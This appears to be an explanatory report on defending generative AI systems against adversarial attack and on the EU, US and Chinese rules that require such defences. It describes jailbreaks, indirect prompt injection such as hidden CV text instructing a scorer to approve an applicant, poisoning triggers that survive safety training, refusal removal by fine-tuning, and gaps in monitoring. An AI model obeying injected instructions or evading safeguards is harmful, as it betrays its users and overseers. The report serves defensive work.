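# Defending higher-risk generative AI systems against adversarial attack before launch: requirements, configuration and evidence

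## What is attacked, and what counts as a defence

Generative AI systems produce text, images, computer code and other content on request. Developers train the underlying models on very large collections of data, much of it from the public internet, which gives the models broad abilities. A model that can explain how vaccines work has probably also learned a lot about pathogens. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are any technical or organisational measures meant to stop people from using or steering a system to cause harm. Some people try to get past these safeguards for research or fun, and others to cause harm. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them.

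The history of adversarial attacks begins in the 2010s, when researchers found that small changes to a picture could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) attack taxonomy, AI 100-2, mentions stop signs that classifiers mistook for speed limit signs and altered images that sent self-driving cars into oncoming lanes. When language models came into wide use, researchers applied some of the same automated search methods to text. Other people found attacks by hand, using plain wording and no mathematics.

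### The model and the system

A model is a trained network, made up of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. A system is what people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

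A deployed system usually includes a system prompt as well as the model. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions and is placed before the user's input. The system may also have safety classifiers, which flag or block harmful exchanges. These are either separate models or small detectors that read the main model's internal activity. The system may have tools, such as a search engine or a mailbox, and it normally has accounts, which determine who can use it and on what terms.

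Attackers face the whole system, but developers sometimes test only the model, which can make the system look more or less secure than it is. The system may block attacks that the model fails to refuse, or it may give a model that refuses very well write access to a user's email, a risk that testing the model alone would miss.

One model also tends to appear in several systems. Its developer might offer it to the public with every safeguard on, to vetted laboratories with some safeguards off, and to other firms that build their own products on it. Each combination of model, safeguards, permissions and user group is a deployment configuration, and a test result applies to the configuration in which it was obtained. Open-weight release is the extreme case, because anyone can download the weights and run the model without classifiers, accounts or logs. The only safeguards left are those trained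 into the weights, and Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that remove the model's refusals through further training.

### The hostile user and the hostile page

Once training is over, two situations account for most of the trouble, and they need different defences.

In one kind of attack, the attacker is the user, who asks the system for something the developer has forbidden, such as working malicious code or help with a weapon. A prompting method that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. A hostile user can try again after every refusal and study the refusals for clues. The people who could be hurt are usually not part of the conversation.

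In the other, the user is honest and the attacker may never access the system. The attacker plants instructions in something the system will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. Prompt injection, a term from 2022, means placing instructions in a system's input to override what its developer or user intended. It is indirect when the instructions sit in content of this kind. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores CVs. An applicant hides text in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview. Vassilev and colleagues describe worse outcomes, such as systems forwarding a user's private email to the attacker, and point out that the victim is often the system's own user.

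Identity checks help against a hostile user but do almost nothing against a hostile web page, because the account holder is the victim and would pass any check. Training a model to refuse dangerous topics has the same weakness, since the attack may involve only an ordinary action such as forwarding an email. Defence against hostile content depends on whose instructions the system follows and how much it can do when it follows the wrong ones.

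The NIST taxonomy also covers data poisoning and model extraction. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training samples so that the finished model misbehaves, perhaps only when a particular phrase appears. In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries to work out its design or parameters. Vassilev and colleagues say an exact copy is out of reach, but researchers have recovered parts of the design of commercial language models this way. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, add that an attacker can use an extracted model to prepare further attacks.

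Neither poisoning nor extraction is a minor problem, but most of the work on a finished model concerns hostile users and hostile content. This is because poisoning happens before the model is finished, and extraction threatens the developer's property first and other people mainly by making other attacks easier. A company that builds on somebody else's model has more reason to worry about poisoning, because Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which hidden triggers survived later fine-tuning (further training for a specific purpose) and even additional safety training.

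### Two senses of "higher-risk"

A system can be higher-risk because of what it is used for, even if the model itself is ordinary. Ranking job applicants, deciding who gets a loan and advising on medical treatment can all seriously harm people who may never see the system. The European Union's AI Act uses "high-risk" largely in this sense. Mistakes in these settings can also be hard to spot. Bengio and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to prescribe a blood thinner to a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. Even an expert needs time to judge an answer to that question, so an answer that an attacker had tampered with could easily look reasonable.

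A system can also be higher-risk because of what its model can do for anyone who gets access. The usual examples are help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the system than with other available tools. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before launch could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. This is a cautious standard, because the companies added safeguards without proof that the models would help.

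Risk by use arises where an organisation deploys the system, so a hospital or a bank can create it by using a general model in a sensitive decision. Risk by capability is present wherever the model is used, so its developer has to deal with it before anyone else builds on the model. Pairing risk by use with hostile content and risk by capability with hostile users is a reasonable first guess, but it fails for agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with the help of tools. For example, a hostile web page could turn an agent with strong hacking skills against its own user's network.

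### The layers, in the order a request meets them

Developers usually combine several safeguards so that if one fails, another may still hold. Bengio and colleagues call this strategy defence-in-depth. Few systems have every layer described here. Configuring a layer involves different work at each stage, but much of it is choosing numbers and writing lists.

Account checks come before any text reaches a model. The developer decides which users must prove their identity or what they are working on, how many queries an account may send, which technical settings users can adjust, and what happens to an account after a violation. Vassilev and colleagues include all of these among their mitigations, but warn that such restrictions can also hinder good uses. Account checks also make trusted access possible, where users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked get lighter safeguards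 than the public.

The next safeguard is the input classifier, a safety classifier that scores the request for signs of harm. The developer decides which kinds of content count as harmful, what score triggers an action, and what that action is. The classifier might block the request, flag it for someone to review later, or trigger a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. A stricter setting catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, such as nurses' questions about overdoses. The share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks is its false-positive rate, and every developer has to decide how high a rate its users will tolerate.

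If the request gets through, the trained model may still refuse it. Developers configure this defence mostly during training, when they choose which data to leave out, which requests the model should decline, and which known attacks to include in the training examples (called adversarial training). Changing any of these choices means training again. A developer can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon, but the prompt is text, like the attack.

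The output classifier checks the model's answer. Its advantage over a check on the request is that a disguised request can still produce a recognisably dangerous answer. Besides the categories and the score, the developer has to decide whether to check the answer in pieces as it appears on the user's screen or to hold it back until it is complete, which is safer but slower.

Tool permissions matter once a system can send email, run code or spend money. Configuring them means deciding which tools the system has, which files and accounts those tools can reach, and which actions need a person's approval. David C reports a rule of thumb from a discussion between two programmers that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, a system that reads email from strangers would have only the privileges one would give a stranger.

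Tools also disrupt the order of the layers, because whatever a tool fetches goes back into the model as new input, perhaps dozens of times in one task. An input classifier that checks only what the user types leaves this route unguarded.

Monitoring comes last, after the exchange is over. Logs can reveal patterns that no single request shows, such as a user splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. The developer decides what to record, what triggers a review and who acts on it. David C suggests recording enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the full input and output and every tool call. He also suggests watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed. Ordinary security software is a poor substitute because conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not detect prompt injection. ExecutiveGov's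 *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this was one of the gaps identified at a NIST workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants.

### Why no layer is expected to be perfect

A diagram in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) shows the layers as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice covers holes in the one before it, as long as their holes fall in different places. Suppose that each of three layers misses one attack in ten. One attack in a thousand gets through all three if the misses are independent, but one in ten does if the same attacks fool every layer. Vassilev and colleagues warn that classifiers built from language models may fail on the same attacks as the models they monitor, so the real figure for most systems probably lies between the two.

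The vulnerabilities come partly from how language models take in text. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page all arrive as one stream of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token from everything so far. Databases had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers solved it with queries that keep commands and data apart, so that the database never executes the data. David C thinks there may never be an equivalent for language models, because they have no internal boundary between instructions and data. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour their instructions or by marking outside text as untrusted, but neither method guarantees that an attack will fail. David C advises treating the model as "inherently confusable" and,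 where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, considering whether it should use a language model.

There are also too many possible inputs to test them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different sequences of only twenty tokens, and real systems accept far longer ones, so testing can cover only a sample. Lists of forbidden phrases fail for the same reason, since an attacker can always reword. Adversarial training has the same problem, because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a game of cat and mouse, and mention a crowd-sourced project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

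Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by the computer scientist Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial inputs is equivalent to classifying them robustly, which is an unsolved problem. Adding a detector therefore does not avoid the difficulty, even though the detector only has to recognise attacks and does not need to know the right response to them. The result gives little indication of how much work it would take to break any particular system.

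Whether some requests are harmful depends on who is asking and why. A civil-defence planner and someone plotting an attack could use the same words to ask about weak points in a country's plans for responding to a biological attack. A classifier that reads only those words cannot tell the two apart, which is a good argument for also using information about the account.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, from November 2025, reported that prompt-injection attacks had become less successful over time, but that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, since 0.93^10 is roughly a half. A system could then stop more than nine attempts in ten and still be breached by half of the skilled attackers who made ten attempts. The attempts are not really independent,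 because attackers learn from their failures, and the figures describe the systems of 2025. Because of the same weakness, Vassilev and colleagues recommend designing the rest of the system on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it.

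## Which defences laws, standards and developers' own policies require

Rules for AI systems require less than perfect defence because nobody can promise that a system will withstand every attack. The rules take the form of binding laws, voluntary codes and technical standards, and developers' own policies. Authorities can enforce a law with fines or by ordering a product off the market. A company chooses whether to sign a code or follow a standard, and it can rewrite its own policy at any time. These categories overlap. California, for example, legally requires the largest developers to comply with their own policies.

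Most of these texts describe a result, using words like "appropriate" or "sufficient", and leave the developer to choose the defences. This makes sense while techniques are changing quickly, because a law that prescribed one kind of classifier could be out of date before it applied. But it also means a developer can read every applicable rule and still not know how many attacks its system has to withstand.

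### Finding the rules that apply

One product can fall under several sets of rules, because some depend on how a system is used and others on the model inside it. Take the CV-scoring system that an applicant could fool with hidden text. Suppose a small software firm builds it on a large developer's language model and sells it to European employers. Under the European Union's AI Act, the firm is the provider, meaning the party that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the firm must meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The employers are deployers, who use the system in their work and have lighter duties. If the large developer's model is powerful enough, the developer also has duties, which don't depend on what the firm builds with the model.

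The company therefore needs to know where it will offer the system, what the system is for, who supplies the model, whose name is on the product and how much computation went into training. It also needs the date of the first sale, because European law exempts some existing products from new requirements.

A small firm can't test much of what it has bought unless the supplier cooperates. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote this clause and made breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

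A firm that turns somebody else's finished system into a high-risk one can also ask the original provider for documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider can refuse if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses, so the firm should check the terms before it starts building.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that robustness in the Act means resilience against accidents such as errors and faults, while cybersecurity means resilience against deliberate attack. Article 15 lists data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with a trained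 model), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The list is not exhaustive and does not mention jailbreaks or prompt injection, but Nolte and colleagues think jailbreaks fit better under cybersecurity than under robustness.

Providers don't have to comply with Article 15 yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules weren't ready in time. The European Union moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring or education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the European Commission had proposed setting the date only after confirming that standards and other compliance tools were available,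 but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. Providers will therefore have to comply by these dates even if the standards are late again.

A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The provider of a generative system may replace the underlying model every few months, and the exemption may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change. A provider would be unwise to assume that it doesn't, because few other changes could affect the system's response to attacks as much.

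Before launch, the provider must have technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and must put the system through a conformity assessment. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems can currently involve an outside assessor, known as a notified body, so the firm with the CV tool would assess its own tool. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product, which may involve a notified body. The European Union has introduced one code for assessors competent in generative AI and another that covers agents, so a provider that needs an assessor can look for one with the right code.

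If a provider follows a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the Commission has accepted for this purpose, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Some high-risk systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on products with digital elements. If such a system meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. One of the conditions is a declaration demonstrating the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so the provider still has to show that protection.

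National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems. The Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. It would supervise a large developer selling its own CV tool, for example, but not the small firm. The office can order access to a system, inspect premises and appoint independent experts. Fines for breaching the high-risk requirements can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). If a company ignores an order from the office, it can face an additional penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

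### How much resilience is "appropriate"?

Article 15 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but only "resilient" against attackers. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the duty is slightly weaker for attacks, perhaps because a provider has less control over what attackers do. On their reading, the provider has to consider the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and revisit that judgement regularly.

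This reading seems right, but it means that a provider could match the state of the art and still have a system that is fairly easy to attack, because skilled people can still break state-of-the-art defences for language models. Whether the system is acceptable would then depend on the damage an attack could do, so a chatbot that is acceptable in a museum might not be acceptable in a hospital.

Article 15 concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. A stranger who hides instructions in a CV fits this description well. A paying customer who jailbreaks the system is a harder case, because the customer has permission to use it, but not in that way. A court might treat the forbidden use as unauthorised, but the wording leaves this uncertain.

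The Act regulates high-risk systems, whereas machine-learning research mostly evaluates models. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must assess each component and then combine the results to assess the whole system. The second step is harder because two layers of defence may miss the same attacks, so the provider must also attack the assembled system.

Providers also have to choose how to measure robustness. Researchers often compare a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs with its accuracy on manipulated ones, and treat a small gap as a good sign. By that measure, a CV tool that is right about 70% of ordinary CVs and 68% of manipulated ones looks more robust than one that is right about 95% and 85%, even though the first tool makes more mistakes on manipulated CVs. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under some measures than others, and they want standards and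 Commission guidelines to settle how providers should choose.

They would like the same for "consistently" and "lifecycle", which the Act doesn't define. A system's resistance to attack could be consistent if it varies little from month to month, but it's unclear how little is enough. "Lifecycle" could mean the time the system is in use, or everything from first design to retirement. The broader meaning would give providers a reason to think about attacks well before they have anything to test.

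Providers must take measures against "AI-specific" vulnerabilities, a term the Act also leaves undefined. Nolte and colleagues propose a test that providers can use now, which is to ask whether the weakness would disappear if a program with fixed, human-written rules replaced the model. By this test, the CV tool's vulnerability to hidden instructions is AI-specific, but the theft of an administrator password is not, because the password would be just as useful to a thief after the replacement.

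### The ban on sexual deepfakes

One European rule on safeguards, the ban on AI-generated sexual imagery, already applies to ordinary image generators as well as high-risk systems. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material depicting identifiable people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material.

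A provider breaks the rule if it intends the system to produce such material. Even without that intent, it breaks the rule if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this. The measures must reliably prevent the system from generating the material, and the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

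The European Union gives examples of suitable measures in a recital, a non-binding part of the preamble that guides interpretation. It lists data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design, output controls, runtime guardrails on prompts, and content classifiers and filters. It also lists restrictions on use, abuse detection, and a way for people to report material and have the provider act on it. These correspond to most of the layers a developer would use anyway. None is compulsory, and there is no required success rate.

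Under the recital, which is more demanding about proof, measures are adequate if they are in line with the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must also take account of workarounds that the provider can reasonably foresee. A provider that has tested only plain requests would struggle to demonstrate this, because people who want such material will obviously try rewording their requests.

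What counts as reasonable depends partly on how the provider releases the system, and the recital mentions open-source releases. Providers have to consider attempts to get around their safeguards that need no "significant technical modification", but the wording does not settle whether further training of an open-weight model counts as one. If it does, a provider could release an open-weight model whose refusals somebody can train away. If it does not, refusal training will rarely be enough by itself, and the provider would have to consider what the model learned in the first place.

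Testing carries its own legal risk because a tester who succeeds may create illegal material. The European Union says the ban covering child sexual abuse material should not stop legitimate red-teaming where national law provides a defence. Before testing starts, a company should therefore get legal advice for every country where its testers work.

Deployers break the rule only if they use a system to make the banned material. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go directly to court. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027. Providers with an open-weight model should probably comment.

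### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones. A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and other security breaches. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

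Adversarial testing is therefore compulsory, but Article 55 sets no pass mark. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail. Developers who sign the code agree to implement safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks given as examples. The suggested mitigations include filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and releasing it to vetted users first. Before putting a model on the market, signatories also send the AI Office a report on it that includes their reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

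What counts as "sufficiently" robust depends on the risk, and signatories must set out in advance how they will judge it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes the relevant passage. For each systemic risk, signatories must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. Setting the tiers in advance makes it harder for a developer to decide after testing that a worrying result is acceptable.

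Signing the code is voluntary. The European Union states that codes of practice, unlike harmonised standards, give no presumption of conformity, so signing doesn't prove that a developer complies with the law. Providers can still use a code that the Commission has found adequate to show how they meet their obligations. A developer that refuses to sign has the same legal obligations and must show in another way that it meets them.

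### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish, implement and comply with a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

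The law sets no minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks and has no list of compulsory defences. Developers choose their own thresholds, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to follow their framework. This encourages vague promises, because a company that commits to stopping 99% of known attacks takes a legal risk that a company promising "robust mitigations" avoids. However, the framework is public, so customers and journalists can see how specific its commitments are.

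New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same pattern. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers should also check Illinois' SB 315 and the federal executive order of 2 June 2026, which has provisions on testing before release. An executive order directs federal agencies, so its effect on a company depends largely on how those agencies carry it out.

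### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

California enforces developers' own frameworks, so the details of those frameworks matter more than they used to. METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025. All of them included safeguards at deployment, but those from Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA had no conditions for halting a launch if the safeguards weren't ready.

Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and Critical. A model that reaches High in biology, for example, needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. Safeguards during development matter because employees and internal tools use a model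 long before customers do.

Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the points at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For misuse, the company's framework requires a safety case (a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough), which a governance body must accept before general release. A developer following this procedure has to explain why its classifiers and filters reduce the risk enough, not just list them.

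The developers' thresholds use different points of comparison. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's High level covers models that give novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a world without generative AI, and Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A new model that is no more helpful than a rival already on sale could easily cross OpenAI's threshold, because the rival did not exist in 2021. Meta could argue that the same model adds nothing unique. An advantage of comparing with the past is that a company can't use a rival's risky release to justify its own.

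Developers' policies also rarely set numerical requirements, although METR notes that xAI and Magic rely more heavily on quantitative benchmarks than most. In its August 2025 framework, xAI required a deployed model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. Outsiders can check this only if they know which queries xAI used and whether it disguised them, because the same model could pass on plain questions and fail badly on jailbreaks.

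A company can also change its framework. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that METR examined paired each capability threshold with required safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI was also planning changes. Anyone checking whether a developer kept its commitments needs the version in force on launch day and should save a copy.

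### China's pass marks

China goes furthest in setting numerical requirements. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets out basic security requirements for these services. The "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but ignoring it would be risky for a provider preparing for the assessment.

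The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that describes the tests in detail. TC260-003 requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including incitement to subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The document also requires two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each, the model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. Providers should check these figures against the current standard before building a test set around them.

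The limit on refusing permitted questions is a good idea that most Western rules lack. Without one, a developer can pass any test of refusals with a model that refuses nearly everything. The limit on answering forbidden questions is less reassuring, because a model can answer 15 of 300 sampled forbidden questions and still pass. A question bank is also a poor test of how a model handles an attacker who rewrites a question after each refusal, so a service could pass comfortably and still be easy to jailbreak. The listed risks reflect the Chinese government's priorities and include political speech that other countries protect.

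### Technical standards

Standards from other bodies are more general. ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard on securing AI, groups its baseline requirements under thirteen principles that cover a system's life from design to retirement. They include assessing threats, testing before release and monitoring the system in use. In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its 2024 profile for generative AI suggest actions such as red-teaming. NIST's taxonomy of attacks also describes mitigations and their limits.

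These documents are voluntary and set no pass mark for resistance to jailbreaks. They are most useful as checklists and for helping a buyer and a supplier agree on what "a secure system" means. A buyer can make a standard binding by putting it in the contract. In Europe, a provider who hopes to use a standard as evidence of compliance should first check that the Commission has accepted it as a harmonised standard under the AI Act, because European standards do not get that status automatically.

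### The rules side by side

The table leaves out Illinois' SB 315 and the executive order. "Evidence" means what the developer has to produce, whether or not anyone outside the company checks it.

| Rule and status | Who it covers | Needed before launch | Evidence | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15. Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | An "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; possible withdrawal from the market |
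| AI Act, ban on sexual deepfakes. Binding since 2 December 2026 | Providers of systems that could foreseeably produce the material; deployers who use a system to make it | "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards, with examples in a recital | Proof that the safeguards prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 55. Binding since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing and mitigation of systemic risks | Documented evaluations and tests | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
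| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter. Voluntary | Developers who sign | Mitigations "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | A framework with measurable risk tiers and a report on each model | Harder to show compliance with Article 55 |
| California SB 53. Binding since January 2026 | Mainly large frontier developers | A published framework that the developer follows | Published summaries of risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |
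| New York RAISE Act. Binding from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A published framework, much as in California | Published safety information; incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's interim measures, binding, with GB/T 45654-2025, recommended | Public services that could influence opinion | A security assessment and a registered algorithm | Results on question banks, with numerical pass marks in the 2024 document | The authorities can order corrections or suspend the service |
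| ETSI EN 304 223 and NIST guidance. Voluntary | Any organisation that adopts them | Security practices such as threat assessment and testing | Whatever the organisation or its customer asks for | Nothing, unless a contract or law refers to them |
| Developers' own frameworks. Self-imposed, but enforceable in California | The company that wrote the framework | Safeguards that match the capability threshold reached | Usually capability evaluations and an internal review | A halted launch in nine of the twelve that METR compared |

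## Writing safeguard requirements that can be tested

A test team cannot measure "appropriate" resilience or "sufficient" safeguards. Before anyone attacks the system, the developer has to replace these words with a statement that a test could disprove.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company identifies how a proposed deployment could plausibly cause severe harm and chooses safeguards against each possibility. It then picks a way to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and a threshold. This is a good start, but safeguards can share blind spots, so the developer also needs a requirement for the whole system.

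### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute is a UK government body that tests leading models and their safeguards. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers.

The developer first states its requirements, which it can take from promises it has already made. For example, if its usage policy forbids customers to carry out cyberattacks with the model, the corresponding requirement makes the developer responsible for preventing such attacks through its safeguards. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes, such as that nobody has stolen the model.

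The second step is a safeguards plan, which can include three kinds of safeguard. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, keep dangerous people from using it. Maintenance safeguards, such as a programme that pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, keep the other two kinds effective over time. Maintenance is easy to neglect because a system without it does just as well in tests on launch day. Developers also have no proven plan to copy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body, sorts safeguards by function but makes no claim about the best combination, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

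In the third step, the developer gathers and documents evidence, which can come from red-teaming the whole system or its parts, running the safeguards on existing datasets, or automated attacks. The institute wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. In the fourth step, the developer makes a plan for repeating the assessment, since people keep finding new jailbreaks.

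Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan for reassessment are sufficient, and writes down why. The institute recommends showing this justification to outsiders who can criticise it and perhaps publishing a redacted version. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, works through the reasoning for a hypothetical developer. The developer's red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and the developer enters that estimate into a model of uplift to judge whether the risk is low. A developer who recorded only the percentage of blocked prompts would lack this estimate.

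The order of the steps matters. A developer who tests first and writes the requirement afterwards can always write one that the system meets.

### Starting from the product

In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teamers should start from the safety specification of a particular product, rather than from the general lists of bad behaviour that many use, because the same output can be fine in one product and harmful in another. For example, a tool for novelists may need to write about crime, while a maths tutor for children doesn't. The specification should take account of the product's tools, its users and the local rules. Testers should know in advance what counts as a breach and how to measure it.

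The argument for testing components together is strongest for agents. An assistant might be allowed to save a sensitive image, and sending email is usually harmless, but emailing that image to the wrong person is harmful. Testing the model's image handling and the email tool separately would not reveal this problem.

A company can leave awkward harms out of its own specification. Wang and colleagues point out that a company may profit from an addictive product that is unhealthy for some users. Such a company has little reason to list addiction as a breach. Testers should therefore spend some of their time looking for harms that aren't in the specification, and the developer should add what they find. If a product has no published specification, Wang and colleagues suggest inferring a plausible one from common industry practice.

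### What a requirement has to contain

A usable requirement covers the harm, the attacker, the deployment configuration, the tolerated failure level and the tolerated burden on honest users.

The harm has to be specific enough for two graders to agree on whether it happened. "Information about biological weapons" is too broad, because it would include many books in any university library. For an agent, the harm is usually an action, such as sending a file to a stranger.

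The description of the attacker should include their skill, money and time. Wang and colleagues add other questions, such as whether the attacker is the user or an outsider, and whether they can keep probing the system. Someone attacking a hosted product usually can't send unlimited queries, because the provider can ban accounts and patch weaknesses, but an attacker who has the model's weights faces no such limits.

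Testers can measure an attacker's costs in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested random combinations of widely available jailbreak techniques for the research organisation FAR.AI. Finding a universal jailbreak with their tools cost about $58 on average for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could require this cost to exceed a stated sum, but the requirement would also have to name the search method. When experts chose the combinations, the number of universal jailbreaks rose from 63 to 385 for Grok and from 18 to 231 for Gemini, even though there were half as many candidates.

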